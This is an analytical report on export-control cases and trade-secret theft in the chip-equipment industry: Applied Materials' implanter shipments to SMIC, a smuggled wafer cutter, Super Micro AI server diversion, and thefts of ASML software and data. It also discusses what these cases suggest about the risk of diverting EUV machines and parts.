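Nobody has publicly traced the EUV parts in the Shenzhen prototype to a seller, but American authorities have traced other chip equipment to China. In the largest case, Applied Materials, one of the suppliers that had pulled their engineers out of Jinhua and YMTC, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over ion implanters that it made and sent to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary.

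### How Applied Materials supplied SMIC

An ion implanter fires charged atoms into a silicon wafer to change how well chosen areas conduct electricity. Fabs need this step, called doping, to form transistors. They use it for both older and advanced chips, according to the technology website 3DTested.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes 56 violations that Applied Materials admitted. The company completed 54 shipments between March 2021 and June 2022 and attempted two more. Each shipment contained the main modules of one implanter. The completed shipments were worth $118 million, an average of $2.2 million each, and the two attempts brought the total to $126 million. SMIC also needed an enclosure and a unit that automates the machine. Applied Materials arranged for both to be made in Asia and shipped from Singapore,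 which was legal because American rules didn't cover them.

Until September 2020 the company built SMIC's implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and exported them directly. That spring it had started planning a "dual-build" process in case Washington restricted customers such as SMIC. On 25 September BIS told the company it now needed a licence to send SMIC this equipment. The next day a managing director at the subsidiary that makes the implanters told staff to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December.

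The new process worked like this:

1. SMIC ordered an implanter, and workers in Gloucester built part of it.
2. Applied Materials sent the unfinished modules to South Korea, along with nearly all the parts needed to complete them.
3. Its subsidiary there, which had mainly refurbished old implanters, finished and tested the modules with help from a local contractor.
4. The subsidiary sent them to SMIC in China.

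Some models included a module that needed no work in South Korea and was only stored there. Applied Materials kept supplying every other customer from Gloucester.

The company had also applied for licences to ship directly, but feared losing SMIC as a customer while it waited. Implanter sales to SMIC brought in $112 million to $150 million a year, and the company estimated that losing all its SMIC business would cost more than $1 billion a year. In January 2021 the managing director warned that several competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately. SMIC was also pressing the company, because a shortage of implanters was delaying its expansion in Beijing.

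### Why BIS rejected the company's argument

The company's trade compliance staff believed that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign-made product. Such a product falls under American export rules only in certain cases, such as when it exceeds the 25% threshold for American content. The staff paid most attention to the hours of labour done in South Korea. They set up their computer system to block shipments to SMIC, then overrode the block whenever a shipment met the conditions on their checklist.

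BIS replied that substantial transformation comes from customs law and is not in the export rules. Production had begun in the United States in response to an order from SMIC, and almost all the parts had come from there. Finishing and testing the equipment abroad did not make it foreign, so it still needed a licence. The 25% threshold applies only to foreign-made products, and hours of labour don't count towards it anyway.

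This reasoning would not make an EUV machine an American product, since ASML assembles it in the Netherlands from parts made in many countries, but it matters for spare parts. An item made in the United States remains subject to American export rules wherever it is, and the droplet generators in EUV machines come from the United States. If someone diverted a droplet generator from a fab in South Korea or Taiwan, BIS could probably bring a case even if no American had handled it for years.

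Accounts differ on whether Applied Materials knew it was breaking the rules. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), a law firm's summary, says BIS cited evidence of "active evasion". The order itself repeatedly calls the company's view a misunderstanding. The licence applications and the checklist fit that description, because a company that was simply ignoring the rules would hardly have bothered with either. But the company moved work to South Korea for the one customer it could no longer supply from Gloucester, which suggests that the purpose of the arrangement was to avoid the licence requirement. The staff may have set out to avoid the rule and also sincerely believed they had found a legal way to do it.

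### What the settlement cost

Applied Materials' $252 million penalty was twice the value of the goods, the maximum the law allows, and the second-largest the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had ever imposed. Supply Chain Dive reports that the largest was the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023. Applied Materials also has to complete two audits of its exports of chip equipment to China, one for 2026 and one for 2027. The people responsible no longer work at the company, according to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). Freifeld and Ward report for Reuters that the company said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations without taking action.

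The $252 million fine was small for a company the size of Applied Materials. It equaled less than four days of the company's 2022 revenue of $25.8 billion, and about a quarter of what the company thought it would lose each year if SMIC took its business elsewhere.

The more serious threat to Applied Materials is a three-year ban on exporting American goods and technology, which BIS suspended on condition that the company pays on time and completes the audits. About 90% of the company's revenue came from outside the United States, so a ban would be devastating. But the order doesn't require the company to get the implanters back, and SMIC presumably still has them.

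If the same limit applied to a single EUV machine worth $150 million, the maximum penalty would be $300 million, which is as much as Seagate paid but under 1% of ASML's annual sales. Losing its licences or its access to American suppliers would hurt ASML much more than a fine.

### When the maker is the supplier

The argument that a diverted machine would be useless without its maker holds only if the maker refuses to help. Applied Materials, which had supplied SMIC since 2000, designed and built the implanters and arranged their delivery, so SMIC didn't need to recruit Applied's engineers or buy parts from a second-hand dealer.

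The case doesn't suggest that ASML has done the same with an EUV machine. Applied Materials could persuade itself that a step in South Korea took its equipment outside the rules. ASML would find it much harder to make such an argument, because exporting an EUV machine from the EU to any Chinese customer requires a licence. This kind of mistake is more likely with parts, because a part wrongly classified as generic could reach China without a smuggler.

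BIS could catch Applied Materials partly because the company was large and kept good records. Investigators had its emails, orders and shipping documents, and the papers attached to some containers named SMIC as the customer. A small dealer selling a used mirror might leave only an invoice describing it as laboratory equipment.

A sale can also break export rules at the final delivery inside China. In another settlement, the Bureau of Industry and Security fined Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, $1.5 million. Exyte admitted to conduct in which a Chinese distributor delivered goods to a customer on the Entity List. A supplier that deals only with a distributor may not know who receives its parts.

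### A wafer-cutting machine bought through an intermediary

The United States charged two Chinese nationals, Han Li and Lin Chen, over a single, much simpler machine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Arrested in United States for Alleged Scheme* (2024) identifies it as a DTX-150, made by Dynatex International of Santa Rosa, California. The machine scores lines in a finished wafer with a diamond, then breaks the wafer along them to separate the chips.

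The alleged buyer was Chengdu GaStone, a company on the Entity List since August 2014. According to the indictment, Li and Chen presented a trading company in Nanjing, Jiangsu Hantang, as the buyer and user. They also allegedly told Dynatex to keep GaStone's name out of the export information. The charges cover May 2015 to August 2018.

GaStone's plans help to explain why prosecutors cared about a wafer cutter. The company was building a factory in Chengdu for chips that handle microwave signals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Such chips have commercial uses but also go into missiles, fighter jets and radar. In a separate case, GaStone's president, Yi-Chi Shih, was sentenced to more than five years in prison for conspiring to illegally export American chips of this type to China. An associate had posed as an American customer to get them.

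Chen pleaded guilty in October 2024 to causing the illegal export of a semiconductor manufacturing machine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting Semiconductor Manufacturing Machine*, she admitted that she knew GaStone was on the Entity List and used the trading company Jiangsu Hantang to hide that GaStone was the real user. In December 2015, she and a co-defendant arranged for the machine to go to China in Jiangsu Hantang's name.

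The plea is strong evidence that the machine left the United States for China, but it doesn't establish that GaStone received or used it. A court was due to sentence Chen in January 2025, but several web searches found no report of the sentence. Prosecutors believed in 2024 that Li was in China, and the charges against Li remain allegations.

The case also took a long time to become public. A grand jury indicted the pair in December 2020, five years after the sale. The indictment then stayed sealed for more than three years, until Chen's arrest in Chicago in 2024, so a search of public records during that time would not have found the case.

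### AI servers and dummy equipment

Prosecutors describe a far larger operation in the case of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

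According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers and pretend they were for its own use. Super Micro shipped the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer. The buyer then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly forged documents so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

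The best-known figure in the case, $2.5 billion, is the value of all the servers the buyer ordered in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They believe the whole scheme diverted billions of dollars' worth, but the March announcement doesn't specify how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

When Super Micro's compliance staff went to see the servers in August 2025, prosecutors say, the real ones were already gone and the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working dummy servers. Some of the same dummies were later placed in a warehouse for Commerce Department inspectors to see. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Sun and another broker loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes.

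Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the board. As of October, Chang had not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. Sun's plea makes it very likely that at least some of the servers were diverted, but a court still has to decide what Liaw did.

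On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of a company called Megaspeed and its customers.

ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that in August Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China. Constantin mentions that American prosecutors charged a California man in the autumn with sending $300 million worth of them there. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American prosecutions involving respectable-looking companies, relabelled goods and stops in Southeast Asia.

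### Would the same tricks work for EUV?

A false buyer would be hard to arrange for an EUV machine, because ASML sends a team to install it and that team could not be fooled by dummy equipment in a warehouse.

Staff in a working fab would soon notice a dummy machine, as would ASML through its remote monitoring. But an inspector checking a machine in storage would see mainly crates. The alleged label-swapping in the Super Micro case is a good reason to open the crates, rather than rely on labels, when checking ASML's 26 decommissioned machines.

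Spare parts are much more vulnerable to this kind of fraud. At the 2019 rate of wear, a fab with 50 EUV machines running continuously would use about 650 droplet generators a year. Ordering twelve more would add less than 2% to that total and supply a hidden machine for nearly a year. An employee could report the extra generators as faulty or worn out early. ASML might notice if it collects and examines the old generators, but it hasn't said publicly whether it does.

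### How the four kinds of equipment compare

The table uses prices and counts from the case documents where available. The figures for an AI server are rough assumptions for a typical model with eight AI chips, because prices vary widely and prosecutors did not give a price per server.

| | EUV machine | Ion implanter | DTX-150 wafer cutter | AI server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $150 million or more | about $2.2 million for the main modules | no public figure in the case | about $300,000 |
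| Weight | 150 to 180 tonnes | no public figure in the case; ships in several boxes | no public figure in the case | about 130 kilograms |
| Number in existence | 340 made by mid-2026 | no public total; SMIC received 54 in this case | no public total | no public total; the alleged scheme needed thousands of dummies |
| Maker's help after delivery | a large installation team, then constant parts and service | installation, parts and some service | probably a little training and repair | very little |

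The equipment for all 56 implanters was worth less than one EUV machine. If SMIC had lost one implanter in transit, it could have waited about a week for the next. A covert buyer of an EUV machine would lose the whole purchase if customs stopped a crate of essential parts.

SMIC also had people who knew Applied Materials' equipment. It bought 180 machines from the company between 2016 and 2020, and many are still running. Unlike EUV machines, implanters have more than one maker, and Applied Materials knew that foreign competitors could quickly produce most of what it sold to SMIC.

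A wafer cutter is simpler still. Its operator has to set the depth and position of the cuts, but an experienced chip factory could probably learn to use and repair it without the maker's help. GaStone's alleged difficulty was in buying the machine, because Dynatex needed a licence to sell it one.

AI servers are the easiest to put into use. A data centre's own technicians can mount one in a rack, connect power, cooling and network, and install the software. The alleged conspirators needed insiders at Super Micro to get their orders approved, but the Chinese customers could start the servers without help from the company's engineers.

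A smuggling network could easily move an EUV machine in crates, despite its weight. At $300,000 and 130 kilograms each, $510 million would buy 1,700 servers weighing about 220 tonnes in total. If the allegation is true, the smugglers moved more than the weight of an EUV machine in about three weeks. The same money would buy only three EUV machines.

The servers were easier to divert than an EUV machine because each one worked by itself. The smugglers could split them among many shipments and customers, and a buyer who received only half of them still had hundreds of working computers. Half an EUV machine cannot print chips, though it would still be useful for study or spare parts.

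### No known case involving EUV equipment

No prosecution, seizure or penalty involving an EUV machine or EUV parts appears to be public in any country. This is based on only one English-language search of news reports for a smuggled EUV machine, a prosecution involving ASML, or seized parts. The search found only reports of the unproven American allegation, including Gore-Langton's article, and of American pressure on ASML. It did not cover court records, customs notices, or reports in Dutch, Korean, Japanese or Chinese. The known court cases over the theft of ASML's secrets concern knowledge and not equipment.

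A case over a whole EUV machine would probably have made international news, so even a narrow search that finds none is fairly good evidence that no authority has announced one. It is much weaker evidence that there have been no cases over parts. A Korean court could fine a dealer over a box of used sensors without any English-language newspaper reporting it, and the court documents might not mention that the sensors came from an EUV machine.

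Cases can also take years to become public. BIS announced its penalty against Applied Materials more than three and a half years after the last attempted shipment, although Reuters had reported a criminal investigation in 2023. The wafer cutter case took over eight years to become public. The first Super Micro charges came within a year of the shipments in spring 2025, but investigators in that case could follow huge volumes of goods and had cameras in a warehouse.

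If someone illegally supplied the Shenzhen team with EUV parts in 2023 or 2024, the lack of a public case by December 2026 would be unsurprising. Investigators might not have found the seller, or prosecutors might be keeping an indictment sealed until the seller travels. The team could also have obtained the parts legally.

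## Court cases over knowledge taken from ASML

In November 2018 a jury in California found that XTAL, a software company founded by a former ASML engineer, had stolen ASML's trade secrets. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sent a Russian engineer to prison for sharing files from ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP with a contact in Russia. ASML has also disclosed that an employee in China took data, although no trial seems to have followed. Nobody is known to have obtained designs for EUV hardware in any of the three cases.

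### XTAL and the software for correcting reticles

Zongchang Yu left ASML in 2012. In January 2014 he set up XTAL near San Jose's airport, and a month later he founded a second company, Dongfang Jingyuan Electron, in Beijing. The fullest account of what followed is a 2022 Bloomberg investigation based on court records. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has the full text on its website.

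XTAL recruited engineers from Brion, an American subsidiary of ASML that develops software for optical proximity correction, or OPC. Light blurs very small shapes, so a square corner on the reticle prints as a round one and a narrow line comes out too short. OPC software predicts the blur and changes the reticle to compensate, for example by making the line longer. An ASML executive who had managed the division testified that a chip made without OPC wouldn't work.

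Two of the engineers took source code with them. Song Lan, a director of engineering, resigned in August 2015. ASML then examined his computer and found that he had been working for both companies at once and had copied ASML files to a hard drive. After ASML told XTAL that it would sue, he ran a program that erased up to 61 gigabytes from the drive. He testified that he had taken the code by accident while backing up his email.

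Wanyu Li, who became XTAL's IT director, copied all two million lines of the OPC code. According to ASML's forensic experts, he put part of it on a server that about 30 engineers at XTAL and Dongfang could use. He broke his drive's circuit board into pieces before handing it over on the eve of the trial. XTAL's lawyer admitted that Li had stolen the code but said nobody else at XTAL knew he had it and that the company never used it.

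The jury sided with ASML on all five claims, which included theft of trade secrets and inducing employees to break their contracts. Jurors had also heard that Yu emailed confidential ASML manuals to his staff and called ASML's internal material "very good reference for our modeling work". By January 2016, two years after its founding, XTAL had a $27 million contract to supply OPC software to Samsung. ASML said it had spent ten years and $100 million developing the same technology.

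None of this was EUV hardware. In a statement after the verdict, ASML (2019) said the code came from a business that was separate from its machines and earned less than 1% of company revenue, and that its core technology was unaffected. ASML had an interest in playing down the loss, but the trial supports its account in that the code at issue was OPC software. The revenue figure understates how useful the code could be. Robert Castellano, an industry analyst, told Bloomberg that mastering OPC could help Chinese chipmakers fit more transistors on a chip. The benefit would probably be greatest for multi-patterning with DUV machines, which China already has. The owner of a diverted EUV machine would need OPC only after getting the machine to print.

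### A judgment ASML couldn't collect

The court first put the damages at $223 million. The final judgment of 3 May 2019 raised them to $845,114,000, according to ASML's trial lawyers, Bartko (2019). That is more than eight times what ASML said the software had cost to develop. The jury had found that XTAL acted maliciously, which allowed punitive damages. These presumably make up much of the total.

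XTAL had filed for bankruptcy before the court entered the judgment, and tried to sell its intellectual property. ASML objected that this property contained ASML's secrets. The day after the judgment, ASML (2019) announced that it would not be able to collect the money but would own most or all of the disputed property. The court also ordered XTAL to stop developing the software that ASML said was contaminated. ASML said it had suffered almost no actual damage, because it still had its code and XTAL's deal with Samsung had fallen through.

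The criminal penalties were light. Li pleaded guilty to a felony and received seven months of electronic monitoring. Lan pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received 90 days of community service. Yu had left for China by the time the authorities went to arrest the three men in May 2019, and in 2022 California still had a warrant out for him.

### Dongfang Jingyuan in Beijing

By then Yu was running Dongfang with support from the Chinese government. The company had signed a research agreement with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2015, and in 2019 it received a Chinese patent covering OPC software, among other things. Beijing later named it a "little giant", a title for promising technology companies that often leads to more investment.

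ASML said in its 2021 annual report that Dongfang was marketing products in China that could infringe ASML's rights, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Warns Chinese Rival May Be Infringing Its Trade Secrets* (2022). ASML had asked certain customers not to help Dongfang and had informed the Chinese authorities. Van Gerven reports in *ASML suspects stolen IP is being commercialized in China* that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, thought it was too early to go to court. Dongfang denied wrongdoing and said it did its own research and respected intellectual property, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

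The best evidence that ASML's code reached Dongfang is the shared server, because engineers at both companies could access it. The patent shows only that Dongfang works on the same kind of software. An expert would have to compare Dongfang's products with ASML's code to establish that they contain it, and no court is known to have ordered such a comparison.

Whether the Chinese government was behind the theft is even less clear. ASML's lead lawyer told the court it was "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government". Five months after the verdict, ASML said it had found no evidence of direct government involvement and that the former employees had wanted to enrich themselves. Neither statement settles the question, because the lawyers were trying to win a case and the company was trying to keep selling machines in China. The jury didn't decide it, because the judge had told ASML to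 focus on XTAL.

### The employee in China

In February 2023, ASML disclosed in its 2022 annual report that a former employee in China had taken "data relating to proprietary technology". ASML did not consider the loss material to its business, but said export controls might have been violated. The company reported the incident to the authorities in the Netherlands and the United States, according to the BBC's *US-China chip war*.

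The Taipei Times reports that the data came from a system ASML uses to store technical information about its machines, and that the employee went on to work for Huawei. Huawei reportedly coordinates China's EUV project, but there is no public evidence that the data reached that project.

Techzine's *Former Chinese employee steals sensitive data from ASML* says the data concerned EUV. ASML's published wording doesn't say this, and eeNews Europe's *ASML admits Chinese data theft may have broken export controls* says the company gave no details of the data. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said its staff in China are not allowed to see EUV technology. If that restriction worked, the data was probably about DUV machines. However, ASML admits in its *Annual Report 2022* that a flaw in access to data made the theft possible, so the employee may have seen more than the job required.

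### The engineer who sent files to Russia

Dutch media call the man convicted in Rotterdam German A., following the country's privacy guidelines. He worked for Mapper, a company in Delft that wrote chip patterns with electron beams instead of light. ASML hired him and more than a hundred other Mapper engineers in early 2019, after Mapper went bankrupt. According to the Dutch newspaper NRC, he operated machines that made parts for electron optics, and ASML did not extend his contract after 2021. He then worked for NXP. Police arrested him in August 2024 after a report from the Dutch intelligence service.

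Prosecutors asked for four years in prison for A. They said he had copied hundreds of confidential documents, delivered USB sticks in Moscow and received €40,000 in cash, according to NL Times' *Dutch prosecutors seek 4-year prison term for Russian ex-ASML worker* (2025). A. admitted having technical documents at home but said they were for his own use.

On 10 July 2025 the court sentenced the former ASML employee to three years in prison for computer intrusion and for giving Russia technical assistance in breach of European sanctions (Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025)). He had shared files in 2023 and 2024 through Google Drive, Telegram and Signal. The court acquitted him of taking similar files to Russia on USB sticks, according to *Netherlands* (2025), a summary by the law firm Duane Morris. It also found no proof that anyone had paid him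 for the files, so it gave him a shorter sentence than prosecutors wanted. No ruling on an appeal appears to be public.

Lyons (2025) reported in The Register that the files included advice on the equipment a chip factory needs and detailed steps for setting up several manufacturing processes. Investigators found 105 ASML documents on A.'s computers and phones. Some were confidential presentations, but none was a blueprint for a machine, and specialists told NRC that the information was fairly generic. A.'s former wife said he had discussed a Russian factory for 28-nanometre chips, which don't need EUV.

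A. had also asked for a quote for a second-hand machine that deposits thin layers on wafers, but the supplier never delivered it. He evidently understood that making chips required equipment as well as documents.

The court reasoned that even outdated information can be very valuable to a country with much less knowledge, according to AFP's *Dutch court jails 'chip spy' Russian for three years* (2025). By the same reasoning, a manual for an early EUV machine could save a Chinese laboratory years of experiments, though it would be of little use to one of ASML's customers.

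### What files can and can't supply

The XTAL case is the clearest example of stolen files saving time, but it is a poor guide to EUV because XTAL's product was software. Anyone who copies a software company's source code has nearly the whole product. XTAL also employed people who had worked on the original, so it is unclear from the case how much the code would have helped engineers who had never seen it.

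Files can also help a company make hardware. IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026) reports that a former Philips engineer copied blueprints for CT scanners in 2017 and that a Chinese competitor, Guoli, still uses the data to make X-ray tubes. But an X-ray tube is a single component, and a company already in that business would have much of the equipment and experience it needed.

Nobody is publicly known to have taken a full set of ASML's EUV files. If someone did, the value of each kind would probably be roughly as follows:

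| Files | What they would help with | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Service procedures | replacing and adjusting parts in the right order | the parts, the tooling, and practice at noticing when a step has gone wrong |
| Fault records | matching a symptom to a cause ASML has seen before | a way to diagnose new faults |
| Machine software | getting past passwords and changing settings | calibration data for that particular machine |
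| Drawings and specifications | checking a part's shape, material and tolerances | a factory able to make the part |

The last row shows the biggest obstacle to copying a machine. Neither the specification for a mirror nor the mirror itself shows how ZEISS polishes and coats it. Those methods are presumably recorded in ZEISS's own files and known to its staff. Even a thief who copied every ASML document in Veldhoven would lack much of the knowledge behind the parts that ASML buys from other companies.

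ASML makes a similar point in its 2022 report. It says its knowledge is spread across its own repositories, its employees, and hundreds of suppliers, customers and research institutes, and it considers its machines extremely difficult to build without that whole network. This claim would reassure investors after a theft, but ASML's difficulty in recovering lost knowledge about the PAS 5500, one of its older machines, supports it.

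Files would be much more useful to someone who already had an EUV machine. To keep using its mirrors, the owner would need to know how to clean, align and replace them, but not how ZEISS makes them. Service procedures and fault records could replace some of the help ASML normally gives, but not the practice its engineers get alongside experienced colleagues. A covert team that included a few former service engineers could get far more out of the same manuals than a team of newcomers.

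### Why the law has limited reach

ASML could prove its case against XTAL because XTAL and many of the hard drives were in California, where a court could order people to hand over evidence. Even there, ASML's lawyers said they never learned everything Lan had done. If the drives had been in Beijing, ASML would have needed a Chinese court's help to examine them. ASML complained about Dongfang to the authorities in China, which was promoting the company.

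Confidentiality agreements are even harder to enforce when an engineer takes no files. They cover secrets but usually can't stop people from using their general skill. Suppose a retired engineer in Shenzhen advises a colleague to align one mirror before another. That advice could be an ASML secret or something any good optical engineer would suggest, and there would probably be no record of the conversation. ASML would have to find out about it, prove what the engineer said, and persuade a court with jurisdiction over the engineer to act.

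The Dutch conviction would also be hard to repeat in a case involving China, because prosecutors relied on European sanctions against Russia. They could have used export controls instead, according to an expert quoted by WorldECR (2025), a trade publication. But those controls cover only listed technology, so prosecutors would have to show that the files contained listed technology. If the files were as generic as A.'s, prosecutors might be able to bring only charges of theft or computer intrusion.

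Companies often discover a theft too late to stop it. ASML examined Lan's computer only after he resigned. On 16 and 17 December 2020, ASML's logs recorded A. downloading documents he didn't need for his work, but no alarm went off, and the downloads were discovered about four years later.

ASML has since tightened its security. By 2022 it had about 300 people working on security, up from ten around a decade earlier. That year the company registered some 2,800 cybersecurity incidents, not counting phishing. NRC reports that ASML and NXP now monitor their networks for suspicious behaviour and restrict what each department can see. Such restrictions are hard to apply to field service engineers, who need a machine's procedures and fault records to repair it. The same files would also most help someone trying to run a diverted machine.
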